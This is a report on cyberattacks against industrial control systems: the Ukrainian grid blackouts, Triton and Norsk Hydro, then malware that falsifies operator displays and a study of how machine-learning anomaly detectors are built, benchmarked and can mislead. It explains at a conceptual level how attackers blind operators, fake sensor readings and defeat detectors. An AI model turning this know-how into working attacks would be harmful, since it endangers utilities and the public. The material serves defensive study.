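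Kyivoblenergo reported that the intrusion lasted from 3:30 to 4:30 p.m. and that all its customers had power again by 6:56 p.m. The three companies took between three and six hours to restore power.

### Trucks and hand-operated breakers

Once the companies had taken SCADA offline, staff could only close the breakers on site. SANS Institute describes field staff travelling to the substations, switching the equipment from automatic to manual mode and closing the breakers by hand. Switching to manual normally also stops remote commands from reaching a breaker, so an intruder still in the network could not have reopened it.

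E&E News reports that Suzanne Spaulding, a senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security, credited the crews who "got in trucks and knew where to go". Their local knowledge mattered because a crew at a company with dead screens and blocked telephones might have to visit a substation to learn whether it had lost power. There they could look at the breaker itself and check its state independently of the control system.

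Coordinating the work was harder. Dispatchers normally know the position of every breaker and decide the order of switching. If they lose that overview, a crew could energise a line that someone else is working on, or connect more load than a line can carry. Dispatchers without SCADA have to keep track from spoken reports. ICS-CERT and E-ISAC do not explain how the Ukrainian companies did this. At the company without internal telephones, the crews must have used another channel, probably mobile phones or radio.

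The companies' local dispatch centres probably helped. Whitehead and colleagues count at least 17 for the 50 or so substations, or about three substations each, which one person can follow by voice. The breakers had also opened within about an hour, so crews could largely put the grid back as it had been at 3:30 rather than work out a new arrangement.

Restoration took hours instead of days mainly because the attackers had switched off the grid without damaging its lines, transformers or breakers. They destroyed converters and disks, but crews could close the breakers by hand without them. The attack was also confined to the distribution companies, so the high-voltage grid that supplied them was presumably ready to deliver power as soon as the breakers closed.

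The substations also still had manual controls from Soviet times. ICS-CERT found that the companies had no plan for their control system being used against them, but they recovered quickly because they were used to running their grids by hand. Power cuts were familiar in Ukraine, where many people had lived with electricity rationing for most of the 1990s.

Warm weather happened to make a few hours without electricity less dangerous than usual. Highs on December 23 were above 10°C in much of the country, far above normal for the season. Hospitals and important government buildings had their own generators.

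### Months without remote control

The companies could not resume normal remote control when power returned, and its loss lasted hundreds of times longer than the blackout. In March 2016 ICS-CERT reported that all three were still operating under constraints, and Idaho National Laboratory notes that they were still running substations by hand more than two months after the attack.

The delay was partly because the companies had to replace the ruined converters and decide which of their computers they could trust. Michael Assante of SANS, who worked on the analysis that E-ISAC published, told E&E News that after such an attack a utility cannot easily know whether more malware is hiding in its equipment. The worry was realistic, since Booz Allen Hamilton records another wave of malicious emails sent to about 100 organisations, including many Ukrainian energy companies, on January 19 and 20,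 2016.

A grid can deliver power for months in this condition, but it has less protection against the next fault. If a tree falls on a line, the breaker can still open automatically, but operators may learn of it only from a crew or a customer. Someone then has to drive to the substation to restore power. The SANS Institute praised the Ukrainian crews but warned of the risks of operating without a central control system.

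### Would a more automated grid recover more slowly?

After the quick recovery, ICS-CERT wrote that US infrastructure generally relies more on automation than Ukraine's and therefore needs a comprehensive plan for running or shutting down safely if attackers turn its control systems against safe operation. The SANS Institute warned that utilities more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand. Both statements are expert judgements, and neither source provides measurements of how long such a recovery would take.

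E-ISAC considers that the Ukrainian companies were interesting targets because they had enough automation for someone to open breakers at many substations remotely. Their advantage was that they had also kept hand controls and people who could use them. A grid's level of automation is therefore a weaker guide to its recovery than what its crews can still do without that automation.

Kyivoblenergo restored 30 substations in about two and a half hours after the intrusion ended. A utility with few field workers and a large territory would be slower, even if every breaker had a hand control. As a hypothetical example, if each substation takes a crew one hour, including the drive, 15 crews could restore 30 substations in two hours, while five crews would need six. If the substations are farther apart and each takes three hours, the same five crews would need 18 hours.

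In the United States, ICS-CERT director Marty Edwards told E&E News that manual control is easier to maintain when staff cover one small region than when they cover several states. In *The Case for Simplicity in Energy Infrastructure*, Assante, Tim Roxey and Andy Bochman argued for putting more people back at the most important sites, or for installing controls that no outsider can reach. One of the three recalled a time when utilities had people like "Fred", who slept at the substation and would change a setting when asked.

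The argument about local controls is plausible but less complete. The same three experts wrote that hundreds of digital devices now support each major piece of grid equipment. If a crew can close a breaker only through such a device, an attacker who ruins the device also prevents manual restoration. In Ukraine the attackers damaged communications and screens, but crews could still work the breakers. However, a modern substation can have both digital devices and a working hand control, so the number of devices alone does not show that a US crew would fail to restore power by hand.

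US utilities had more plans than the Ukrainians but perhaps less practice. Tom Fanning, the head of the large US utility Southern Company, said of running the power industry manually, "We used to do it." E&E News describes a review by the federal energy regulator and NERC, published in January 2016, which found that all nine utilities examined had detailed plans for recovering from a widespread blackout. The review also listed 102 pages of possible improvements, such as more battery backup. A blackout plan may still assume that the control system works, or at least that attackers are not using it against the operators. The Ukrainian companies had no plan for such an attack and recovered anyway, which suggests that practice mattered more than written plans.

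Automation also speeds up recovery from ordinary faults, because dispatchers can find and isolate the damage without sending anyone. Cris Thomas, a strategist at the security company Tenable, said that pursuing manual operation at the expense of cyberdefences was a step backward, and recommended better patches and secure programming. Those measures would have done little against this attack, because the attackers used stolen passwords and the control system's normal functions. E-ISAC found no sign that they exploited programming errors. Stronger login checks would have been more relevant, but a utility would still need a way to recover if somebody got past them.

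After an attack that only opened breakers, a more automated utility with plenty of crews and working hand controls could probably recover about as quickly as the Ukrainians did. A utility that had cut its crews or removed its hand controls could take much longer. No comparable attack has tested this on a highly automated grid, and the 2016 attack on Kyiv was also in Ukraine. A utility can better estimate its own recovery time by counting its crews, timing their drives to substations and checking which breakers a person can still close on site.

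## 2016 to 2022: blinding combined with attacks on protection and safety systems

Ukrainian crews ended the 2015 blackout by closing breakers by hand. A year later, attackers caused a shorter blackout near Kyiv with malware that also included a tool for disabling protective equipment. One analyst concluded that the attackers wanted crews to restore power by hand again, this time without working screens or protection, so that the restoration would damage the grid. In 2017, intruders at a Saudi refinery reprogrammed the safety system. Neither the 2016 nor the 2017 attack is known to have damaged equipment.

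### An automated blackout near Kyiv

The second blackout began just before midnight on December 17, 2016, at the Pivnichna transmission substation outside Kyiv. Idaho National Laboratory reports that Ukrenergo, the national grid operator, had lost control of the substation by midnight and that parts of the city and region lost power. Its *Baltavia Substation Power Outage* (2020) gives the lost load as 200 megawatts and the duration as 1.25 hours. That was more load than in 2015, but fewer customers lost power, and manual operation again helped staff recover quickly.

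People had opened the breakers remotely in 2015, but this time a program opened them at a preset time. The Slovak security company ESET named the malware Industroyer, and Dragos called it CrashOverride. It could send commands in four of the communication protocols that substations use. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE*, published in June 2017, describes a mode that endlessly repeats the command to open a breaker, so that a dispatcher who closes the breaker sees it open again. A crew would then have to drive to the substation and cut its communications before running it by hand.

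Slowik (2018), in *Anatomy of an attack*, reconstructed the operation from logs and recovered files. Some time after the breakers opened, the malware started a wiper that deleted configuration files for the substation's control software and left the infected computers unable to restart. These computers communicated directly with the grid equipment, so staff would lose their view of it and remote control over it.

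The intruders left signs five days before the blackout. On December 12, they used one administrator account to try the same password on more than 100 computers in quick succession. Antivirus software would have missed most of the operation, because the intruders relied on stolen passwords and ordinary administrative tools. Slowik recommends watching for unusual logins and file transfers inside the control network.

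MITRE's *Industroyer* (2021) lists the malware under loss, denial and manipulation of view. The evidence for manipulation is thin. In 2017 Dragos inferred from ESET's analysis that one component could make screens show breakers as closed when they were open, and MITRE's entry closely follows the wording of that report. A year later, with more data, Slowik described the same component as switching breakers on and then off, and did not mention a false status. Industroyer is one of the few examples of a falsified view in MITRE's catalogue, but the entry probably reflects what analysts thought the malware could do rather than what operators saw during the attack.

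### A trap for the people restoring power

A protective relay measures the current, voltage or frequency on a piece of grid equipment and opens a breaker, without an operator, when the values become dangerous. The attackers had a tool that could put one type of Siemens relay into its software-update mode, in which it provides no protection until someone restarts it by hand. Siemens had issued a fix in July 2015, but many utilities had not installed it.

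Analysts first saw this tool as an addition to the blackout. In 2017 Dragos suggested that disabling relays could spread the disruption to more of the grid, and in 2018 Slowik thought the tool was meant to hinder operators' recovery. In 2019 Slowik, then an analyst at Dragos, proposed that the outage was only the first step towards physical damage. *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction* (Greenberg, 2019) reports that Slowik based this conclusion on the order of events in Ukrenergo's network logs.

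| Step | Purpose, according to Slowik in 2019 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open the breakers | Make staff hurry to restore power | The power was off for 1.25 hours |
| Wipe the substation's computers | Keep staff from seeing the state of the equipment | The wiper ran |
| Disable four protective relays | Leave equipment unprotected when the power returns | The messages went to the wrong addresses |

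In this plan, the loss of view would have left staff who restored power by hand with almost no way to know that the protective relays were off, and an overload could then have burned out a transformer or a line. Sergio Caltagirone, Dragos' director of threat intelligence, told Greenberg that the response ultimately harms the victim.

The order of the steps is the best evidence for this theory. Disabling a relay on a dead line does nothing to prolong a blackout, but it leaves the line without that relay's protection when someone switches it back on. After 2015, the attackers also had good reason to expect operators to restore power manually.

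The evidence that the plan would have caused serious damage is weaker. A line without a relay can carry power safely until there is a fault or an overload. Hurrying to switch the power back on makes an overload more likely but not certain. The substation may also have had backup relays, and Dragos did not have complete information about its protection. Greenberg reports that the attackers hoped for outages of weeks or months. Dragos estimated in 2017 that an outage would last hours or perhaps a few days, but that estimate did not assume burned-out transformers.

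The timing may have been wrong too. Greenberg writes that the wiper ran an hour after the breakers opened, which would have left staff blind for the last 15 minutes of the outage. In the samples Slowik examined in 2018, the delay was two hours. If it was also two hours at Pivnichna, power was back before the screens failed, and the relay tool would have come too late even with the right addresses.

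A programming error in how the tool handled network addresses made it, in Slowik's words, "effectively useless". Testing it on a single relay over a network would probably have revealed the mistake. The attackers had evidently put more care into opening breakers than into the step meant to do lasting damage. Slowik's theory is still the best explanation of why they included the relay tool and used it last.

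Later attacks in Ukraine again combined switching breakers with wiping data. In April 2022, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported that defenders had stopped a new version of Industroyer at an energy company, along with wipers meant to disable its computers. The security company Mandiant reported that in October the same Russian group opened breakers through a substation's own control software, then ran a wiper on the company's office network two days later. Wiping at that point could destroy evidence but not blind the people restoring power.

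### Triton: an attack on the system that acts when operators do not

Refineries and chemical plants have safety systems with their own controllers and usually their own sensors. If the pressure in a vessel passes a fixed limit, the safety controller shuts down that part of the plant, whatever the ordinary controllers or the operators are doing. It therefore protects the plant even when operators believe nothing is wrong because their display is false.

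In 2017 intruders installed malware known as Triton or Trisis on safety controllers at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. The malware let them read and change a controller's memory while the controller kept running its normal program. They could have used it to keep the controller from responding to a dangerous pressure while the safety system still looked healthy to operators.

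A shutdown in August 2017 exposed the intrusion. The controllers, made by Schneider Electric under the name Triconex, contain three processors that run the same program and compare their results. The security company FireEye investigated and reported that the processors' copies of the program had failed a comparison check. The controllers then stopped the process safely, as designed. FireEye thought the intruders had caused the shutdown by accident while developing their attack.

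Intruders have difficulty hiding in safety controllers because these controllers stop when they cannot confirm their own state. An intruder's mistake can therefore halt the plant, and engineers then have to find out why. Many ordinary controllers keep running after a small inconsistency because stopping production is expensive. Even so, an earlier shutdown in June did not expose the attack. Julian Gutmanis, who helped respond to the incident, later said that it had looked like an equipment fault and that the plant had restarted. As at Maroochy, staff initially had no reason to suspect sabotage rather than a malfunction.

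A physical key on the front of the controller could have blocked the intruders. Turning it from the programming position to another position prevents new programs from being loaded, but at Petro Rabigh it was in the programming position. An attacker working over a network cannot turn the key, although the protection depends on staff turning it back after maintenance.

Nobody has established what the intruders planned to do next. The attack could have led to an explosion or a gas leak, as Greenberg notes, but only if something besides the disabled safety system pushed the process past its limits. The intruders could have waited for an ordinary fault or created a dangerous condition through the plant's main control system, which would have required much more knowledge of the refinery.

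Dragos' *Stuxnet to CRASHOVERRIDE to TRISIS* treats all three attacks as attempts to undermine the integrity of a process, with larger aims than stopping it immediately. Only Stuxnet is thought to have achieved such an aim. Analysts infer the aims of the other two attacks from unfinished or broken tools.

### Norsk Hydro: losing the view without an attack on the process

Criminals can blind a plant's operators even if they have no interest in how the plant works. On March 19, 2019, ransomware called LockerGoga encrypted files across the network of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries. The attackers wanted payment to unlock the files. They did not send commands to furnaces or presses, but many plants relied on the encrypted computers to monitor production and look up customer orders.

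The effects varied with how much each business relied on those computers. Hydro reported that its power plants ran normally and that its smelters kept producing with more manual work. The division that presses aluminium into shapes such as window frames was hit hardest and ran at about half its normal output a few days after the attack. It makes many products to individual orders, so its workers needed current data for each job.

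The BBC reported that the attack affected 22,000 computers at 170 sites. Employees worked with pen and paper, and some retired workers returned to help run production lines the old way, while other lines stopped. Hydro refused to pay the ransom and rebuilt its systems from backups. It estimated the loss in the first week at 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner, and the eventual cost was about $70 million.

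The ransomware left a demand for payment, so Hydro's staff knew immediately that they had lost their data. They were therefore able to disconnect networks and switch to manual work, as the Ukrainian dispatchers had done. The attack was still very expensive, even though nobody had studied aluminium production to design it.

### Imitations of a working plant

Between 2016 and 2024, analysts and researchers described three programs that showed operators a false but normal-looking process. None is known to have worked in an attack on a real plant.

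FireEye described the first, Irongate, in June 2016, after finding copies submitted to a public malware-scanning service in 2014. Irongate recorded five seconds of normal data from a controller and replayed it to the monitoring screen while sending different values to the process. Stuxnet had similarly replayed a 21-second recording, but Irongate worked only with Siemens software that engineers use to simulate a controller on an ordinary computer. Siemens confirmed that Irongate would not work against its standard equipment in operation. Its author is unknown, and FireEye thought it might be a test or a research project. It shows that somebody copied Stuxnet's idea, but not that they could carry it out in a plant.

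In 2017, Luis Garcia and colleagues presented Harvey in *Hey, My Malware Knows Physics!*. Harvey is a rootkit, malware that hides in a device's basic software, and they built it for a widely used Allen-Bradley PLC. It works below the control program. When the program sends a command to the equipment, Harvey replaces it with a harmful one. It then uses a model of the power grid to calculate what the sensors would have shown if the original command had gone through, and sends those values to the control program and the operators.

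A recording cannot react in this way. If the operators of the tank in the earlier example commanded the inlet valve to close, a replay would continue to show yesterday's level, and an attentive operator would notice that the command had made no difference. A program like Harvey would keep the valve open but display a level that stops rising. It could also defeat the secret signals designed to expose replays, because the rootkit receives the commands that contain them and can calculate the expected response.

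The researchers tested Harvey on a laboratory power grid with real equipment. They needed to understand the PLC's internal software and have a good model of the grid. The imitation is only as accurate as that model, and it covers only the readings that pass through the infected controller, so a meter connected to another device would still show the correct readings.

In 2024 Ryan Pickren and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology demonstrated an easier route in *Compromising Industrial Processes using Web-Based Programmable Logic Controller Malware*. Many modern PLCs contain a web server that lets staff monitor and control equipment from a browser. Their malware infects the web pages on this server without changing the PLC's control program or firmware. When an operator opens a page, the malware runs in the browser, where it can change the displayed readings, hide alarms and send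 commands with the operator's authority.

The researchers tested the attack on a PLC from the German manufacturer Wago, sabotaging an industrial motor while the screen appeared normal. They found that all the major PLC makers, which together hold about 80% of the world market, sold at least one model vulnerable to this kind of attack. The false values exist only in the browser, so a historian that gets its data another way would expose them, as it would other tampering at the HMI.

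### What an attacker has to know

In *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*, Green, Krotofil and Abbasi examined what an attacker must do to hide even a simple attack. Their test rig had two water tanks, and they aimed to pump water from the first into the second until it overflowed. A local HMI, a historian and a remote control centre could each reveal the attack. The control centre received its data from an RTU with its own level sensor on the first tank, where a falling level would show that the second was filling.

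In one version of the attack, the researchers sent the HMI a constant, normal level for the second tank, and they explain that the same method would work on the historian. They took the RTU offline rather than try to deceive the remote centre, because such units may report only a few times a day and often lose their connection anyway. In the other version, they made the PLC keep its last level reading, which gave both the HMI and the historian a false level. The RTU's separate sensor would still have exposed the overflow, so an attacker would have had to compromise that device as well.

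Most of the work came before either attack. A control program copied directly from the PLC may have no comments or descriptive names, so an attacker cannot easily tell which value operates which valve. The HMI's files show what operators see, the historian's files link names to values, and engineering drawings show mechanical safeguards that no command can override. Green and colleagues found that no single source provided all of this information. They judge that an attacker without it is unlikely to achieve more than obvious disruption.

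| Attack or demonstration | Effect on the view | Knowledge of the process it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Norsk Hydro | Removed | None |
| Industroyer's wiper | Removed | Which files the control software uses |
| Irongate | Five-second recording | Little, in a simulation |
| Two-tank rig | Constant level, with the remote link cut | Every sensor, valve and display involved |
| Web-based malware | Altered in the browser | Which values cause damage and which look normal |
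| Harvey | Calculated from a model | A working model of the grid |

Deception also becomes harder the longer it has to last. The constant level shown on the two-tank rig might go unnoticed for the time it takes to fill a tank, especially if nobody tries to operate a valve. Over a whole day, operators would expect the level to move and would issue commands that should affect it. The false display would then have to respond as the real plant would, which requires something closer to Harvey.

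Blinding operators is easier to repeat across sites than falsifying their displays. Ransomware works on any company's Windows computers, and Green and colleagues note that their method of taking an RTU offline might work throughout an organisation that uses a single model. Hiding an overflow requires a new study of each plant, even if two water works are similar in design, because the equipment, layout and settings differ. AI tools may shorten that study, but an attacker still has to obtain the plant's files. Green and colleagues therefore recommend that plants restrict access to the documents that link signal names to physical equipment, keep fewer copies of them and record who opens them.

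## Machine-learning anomaly detectors: how they watch a process and how they were tested

On the two-tank rig, readings from a separate sensor still showed signs that the level on the main displays was false. People rarely compare readings across a plant closely enough to notice such signs, but a program can do it every second. An anomaly detector learns from recordings of normal operation how the readings usually move together, and raises an alarm when they stop doing so. It works on the same principle as the residual tests for grids, but engineers do not have to write down the plant's equations first.

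Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, counted 130 new proposals for detecting intrusions in industrial systems in 2021 alone. Most of the proposals they reviewed use machine learning. Many detectors score well on a few public data sets, but the data come mainly from small testbeds and simulations, and it is much less certain that the detectors would perform as well in a working plant.

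### From a window of readings to an alarm

Many detectors train on normal data alone, because few plants have labelled examples of attacks and a detector trained on such examples might recognise only those attacks. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) built several such detectors for *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*. Each takes as input the last 50 readings from every sensor and actuator. For the tank in the earlier examples, these would include the level, the flows in and out, and the states of the valve and pump.

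The detector predicts the next reading of each signal. When the actual readings arrive, it squares the difference between the predicted and actual value of each signal and averages the squares into one error score. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Fung and colleagues chose the threshold by running each neural network on normal data it had not trained on and taking the value that only 0.05% of the scores exceeded.

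A detector may also raise an alarm only if the error lasts for a set time, such as ten seconds. This filters out brief spikes, like the ones when a pump starts, but delays every genuine alarm by the same amount.

The main designs differ in how they compute the expected readings. An autoencoder compresses the current readings into a few numbers and then reconstructs them. Because it was trained only on normal combinations of readings, it reconstructs unusual ones poorly, such as a rising level with the inlet valve closed. Recurrent networks carry information from one reading to the next, so they can account for how long a pump has been running. Graph models learn which signals help to predict which others. A graph model might predict the tank's level mainly from its valve and flow meters and give little weight to a pressure gauge at the other end of the plant.

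### A physical rule for the tank

Other detectors use rules that a person can read. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, in *GeCos Replacing Experts*, presented such a detector, GeCo, at a security conference in 2025. GeCo tries many simple formulas for each signal and keeps the one that best fits the normal data. For a tank in the SWaT water-treatment testbed, it found this formula for the level one second later:

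next level = level + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

An engineer would write much the same equation. Inflow raises the level, outflow lowers it by almost the same factor, and the last term is a small correction for noise.

GeCo then keeps a running total of its errors. At each step it adds the size of the latest error and subtracts an allowance for normal error, but the total never falls below zero. GeCo raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, which it derives from the highest total reached on normal data.

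Suppose the tank is filling by one unit a minute and an attacker freezes its level reading at 60. Each minute the formula predicts 61 and the detector receives 60, an error of 1. The detector subtracts an allowance of 0.2 and adds the remaining 0.8 to its total, which passes a threshold of 3 after four minutes. The tank would overflow after 40 minutes, so operators have 36 minutes left. This works only if the flow readings are accurate. If the attacker also falsified them to match a steady level, the formula would predict 60 and the error would be zero.

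### SWaT, WADI and BATADAL

Researchers have tested most of the detectors discussed here on one or more of three data sets. All three concern water.

| | SWaT | WADI | BATADAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Treatment testbed | Distribution testbed | Simulated town network |
| Signals | 51 | 123 | 43 |
| Normal data | 7 days | 14 days | 1 year |
| Attacks | 36 in 4 days | 15 in 2 days | 14, half of them for the final test |

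SWaT is a small but complete plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) that filters about 19 litres of water a minute. Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017), in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, recorded it once a second for 11 days. They altered sensor readings before the controllers received them, and 26 of the 36 attacks affected a single point. In one attack, they shut off the pump that empties the first tank and held the tank's level reading at 700 millimetres for 12 minutes to try to make the tank overflow. The readings then took nearly two hours to settle. In another, they raised the reported level of a different tank to 1,100 millimetres, so the controller kept pumping water out while the real level fell below its low mark.

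SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* gives the number of attacks as 41, while Fung and colleagues used 32. WADI, from the same university, is larger and was less stable. SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* records that in 2019 the university removed data from periods when the plant had been unstable.

BATADAL, a 2017 competition, comes closest to the problem of falsified displays. *Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (Taormina, Galelli and colleagues, 2018) describes the competition's simulated network of 429 pipes, seven tanks and nine PLCs, with hourly readings. In one attack, a controller receives a false tank level of 0.5 metres and runs two pumps for 60 hours, until the tank overflows at 6.5 metres. To hide this, the attacker also applies a changing offset to the level that the SCADA system receives. Other attacks replace current readings with those from the same hour one or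 two days earlier.

### What the detectors scored

Most studies report precision and recall. Precision is the share of a detector's alarm time that falls within attacks, and recall is the share of attack time that the detector flags. The F1 score combines the two and reaches 1 only if both are perfect.

*Two-phase Dual COPOD Method for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control System* (2023) lists F1 scores on SWaT of 0.86 for a convolutional network (which looks for short patterns in time), 0.80 for a recurrent network and 0.52 for an autoencoder. Wolsing and colleagues ran six detectors themselves and compared GeCo with 33 rules engineers had written by hand. They also counted false alarms, treating each unbroken run as one.

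| Detector on SWaT | F1 | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeCo, learned formulas | 0.86 | 86% | 4 |
| Invariant, learned yes-or-no rules | 0.81 | 86% | 182 |
| Engineers' 33 rules | 0.79 | 53% | 3 |
| SIMPLE, four basic checks | 0.78 | 75% | 18 |
| Seq2SeqNN, a neural network | 0.18 | 75% | 36 |

The neural network may be better than this table suggests, since its developers had reported 20 false alarms and 81% of attacks detected. Wolsing and colleagues also chose two of GeCo's settings separately for each data set. With default settings, GeCo still found all five attacks on a chemical process without a false alarm.

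Seven teams entered BATADAL, which combined detection speed and accuracy into one score. A program that always signalled an attack would have scored 0.75. The winners, Housh and Ohar, scored 0.970 by simulating the town's hydraulics and comparing the results with the reported readings. They had the same computer model of the network that the organisers had used to generate the data, an advantage no real utility would have. The next three entries, all based on statistics or neural networks, scored between 0.896 and 0.949. The lowest-scoring entry, which learned from examples of attacks, detected only three of the seven attacks in the test and scored 0.534. GeCo later detected all 14 BATADAL attacks without a false alarm.

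### Eighty-six false alarms a day

A detector that makes one decision a second makes 86,400 a day. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of normal seconds, it raises about 86 false alarms a day, or one every 17 minutes. A plant attacked once a year would have more than 31,000 false alarms for each real one, and operators would soon stop responding. To raise only one false alarm a week, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 0.00017% of normal seconds.

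False alarms come in runs. A pump that starts sluggishly might keep the error above the threshold for 30 seconds, which operators would experience as one alarm, not 30. The number of separate alarms is therefore a better measure of the burden on a control room than the percentage of seconds. Over the roughly five days of the SWaT attack recording, GeCo averaged less than one false alarm a day, the neural network about seven, and Invariant about 35.

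Short recordings cannot establish that a detector's false-alarm rate is low enough. GeCo raised no false alarms in WADI's two days of attack data, but a detector that averages one false alarm a day would have about a 14% chance of doing the same.

Detectors that make decisions less often also raise fewer false alarms. At BATADAL's rate of one decision an hour, a 0.1% error rate gives about one false alarm every six weeks. Hourly decisions suit BATADAL's attacks, which last from 24 to 110 hours according to *PIA* (2026), but the tank that overflows in 40 minutes could do so between two readings.

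### Scores that flatter a detector

Many studies of time-series detectors use a scoring rule called point adjustment, which counts a whole attack as detected if the detector raises an alarm at any moment during it. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) gives the rationale that one alarm is enough for an operator to look into the event and find the rest.

Random guessing also scores well under this rule. A program that ignores the plant and raises an alarm in a random 1% of all seconds has a 99.8% chance of sounding at least once during a ten-minute attack. Attacks fill about 12% of SWaT's test recording. If each lasted ten minutes, the program's F1 score would be about 0.96 with adjustment and 0.02 without it. *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) summarises experiments by Kim and colleagues in which random scores beat leading detectors on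 most benchmarks after adjustment and came last without it. The review *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025) lists two detectors with F1 scores above 0.97 on both SWaT and WADI, but such figures mean little unless the scoring rule is known.

Unadjusted scores can also be misleading, because long attacks count for more than short ones. *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2024) divides SWaT's test recording into six parts, and one part, about a day long, contains 37,559 of the 54,621 attack seconds. A detector that found every attack second in that part and missed every attack in the other five would have a recall of 0.69. With no false alarms, its F1 score would be 0.81, slightly better than the recurrent network's. The recurrent network, whose recall was 0.68, may have detected attacks throughout the recording, but it is impossible to tell from its F1 score.

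Seq2SeqNN, by contrast, raised an alarm in three quarters of the attacks but scored only 0.18 because its alarms covered little of the attack time. It might still be useful to an operator who needs only one timely warning.

Newer measures reward early detection and give less weight to long attacks, but only 16 of the 609 papers that Lamberts and colleagues reviewed used the newer time-aware ones. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested the replacements for point adjustment on six other time-series benchmarks. None rewarded a random detector given one attempt, but some did when Lyu reported only the best of several attempts, in one case the best of three. Measures built on precision and recall were much less prone to this, so researchers can avoid most of the problem by using those measures and reporting every run.

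### Few attacks, and simple methods that find them

The SWaT data set contains only a few dozen attacks, each carried out only once. Lamberts and colleagues consider the data nearly useless for judging whether a detector can recognise a particular kind of attack. The papers they reviewed used an average of 1.3 data sets, so a method that happens to suit SWaT can appear to work well in general.

Some of the attacks are also very obvious. Fung and colleagues measured how far each one moved a signal from its normal average. The largest change in WADI was 91 standard deviations, which an ordinary limit alarm should catch. Other attacks stayed well within the normal range, so the difficulty of the test varies. BATADAL has a different flaw. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) points out that after one attack meant to make a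 tank overflow, the level returns to its usual cycle at once, although a tank that full should take time to drain.

This helps explain why simple methods do so well. SIMPLE's four basic checks detected as many SWaT attacks as the neural network, with half the false alarms. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) reports that principal component analysis, a much older linear method that finds which signals usually rise and fall together, had an F1 score of 0.88 on SWaT, slightly above the convolutional network's score.

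SWaT may favour linear methods. The survey attributes the result to the many linear relations between SWaT's sensors and actuators, and Taormina and colleagues argue that water networks in general are nonlinear and suit neural networks. A plant should still try the simple method first and adopt a deep-learning method only if it finds attacks that the simple one misses.

Newer work casts doubt on whether any single detector is enough. *Between Zeros and Ones* (2026) notes that the label "attack" covers slow drifts, sudden jumps and stale readings, and that the public data sets contain different mixtures. *Poster* (2026) compares two detectors that watch network traffic with two that watch the process, one of which is GeCo. For one type of attack, neither process detector gave reliable alarms.

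### When normal operation changes

A threshold depends on the plant continuing to behave as it did during training. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested this by calculating a common error score for five detectors and setting each threshold so that 1% of the normal training data exceeded it. On SWaT's test recording, the scores of the four machine-learning detectors exceeded their thresholds for 78 to 80% of normal operation, or about 19 hours a day. The fifth detector, GeCo, exceeded its threshold for 1.3%.

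The detectors' developers used other scores and thresholds, so these alarm rates don't apply to the detectors as designed. But the comparison shows that a threshold from one week can fit the next badly. Shi and colleagues could not identify the physical cause. Recovery from attacks may contribute, since the researchers label the plant as normal again while its levels are still settling.

One remedy is to keep updating the detector's model of normal behavior, but the detector can then learn a long attack as normal. Shi and colleagues measured performance as the probability that a random moment during an attack gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal moment. Guessing would give 0.5. Updating raised the graph model GDN's result from 0.45 to 0.79 on WADI, but lowered GeCo's from 0.89 to 0.52 on SWaT, barely better than guessing. An attacker could also exploit the updates deliberately.

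One partial solution is to update only when errors have been high for most of the recording. Across 15 combinations of detector and data set, this gave an average of 0.81, compared with 0.75 for never updating and 0.76 for always updating. The decision to update requires the whole recording, so a plant could not use the method in this form during an attack.

### Alarms that point to the wrong sensor

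When an alarm indicates only that something in the plant is abnormal, operators have dozens of signals to check. Earlier studies suggested looking at the signals with the largest errors, and in one study this led to the right place in eight of ten attacks. Fung and colleagues repeated the test with many more attacks. The signal with the largest error was the one under attack in 39% of detected cases for the convolutional network, and in 24 to 30% for two recurrent networks. More elaborate explanation methods did no better at the moment of the alarm.

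Timing causes much of the difficulty in identifying the falsified sensor. In one SWaT attack, the false reading from a chemical sensor did not produce enough error by itself to raise an alarm. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, after the controllers had reacted and many other signals had become abnormal. This is a serious weakness when a display has been falsified, because operators who trust the explanation of the alarm may check a sensor that is reading correctly and go on believing the false one.

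Fung and colleagues got better results by combining several explanation methods and by analysing the data from the start of the attack, although operators would have to estimate when the attack began. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) proposes looking at how pairs of sensors and actuators interact instead of ranking each signal alone.

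GeCo avoids part of the problem by using a separate formula for each signal. Each alarm shows which formula failed, with the predicted reading next to the reported one. When Wolsing and colleagues showed six engineers three attacks on the SWaT tank, the engineers misread only one of the 18 cases. They were less sure about a false alarm, which three of the six recognised. The engineers came from the researchers' own contacts and looked at one simple tank, so the evidence is encouraging but early.

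### From testbeds to working plants

None of the results above comes from a plant that supplies customers. Lamberts and colleagues note that operators rarely share the data researchers would need. The security company Kaspersky sells an anomaly detector, and its *SWaT testbed* demonstrates the product on the Singapore data. That demonstration does not show how the detector performs for a utility.

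Subhash Lakshminarayana of the University of Warwick told Communications of the ACM that machine-learning detectors will inevitably replace those based on physical models, but that their lack of explanations is still a major barrier to real use. His prediction of replacement looks doubtful for water systems. GeCo, which learns a physical model from data, outperformed the neural network on all four data sets that Wolsing and colleagues tried.

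The number of signals may limit GeCo more than accuracy does. On a large server, it needed 15 hours to learn 48 signals from SWaT but 47 days to learn 122 from WADI, because it tries many combinations. Engineers could shorten this by specifying which signals belong together, but they might leave out a connection they did not know about.

Three of the six engineers asked whether the researchers would test GeCo in their own plants. A utility could begin such a trial by running the detector for several months and counting its alarms while hiding them from operators.

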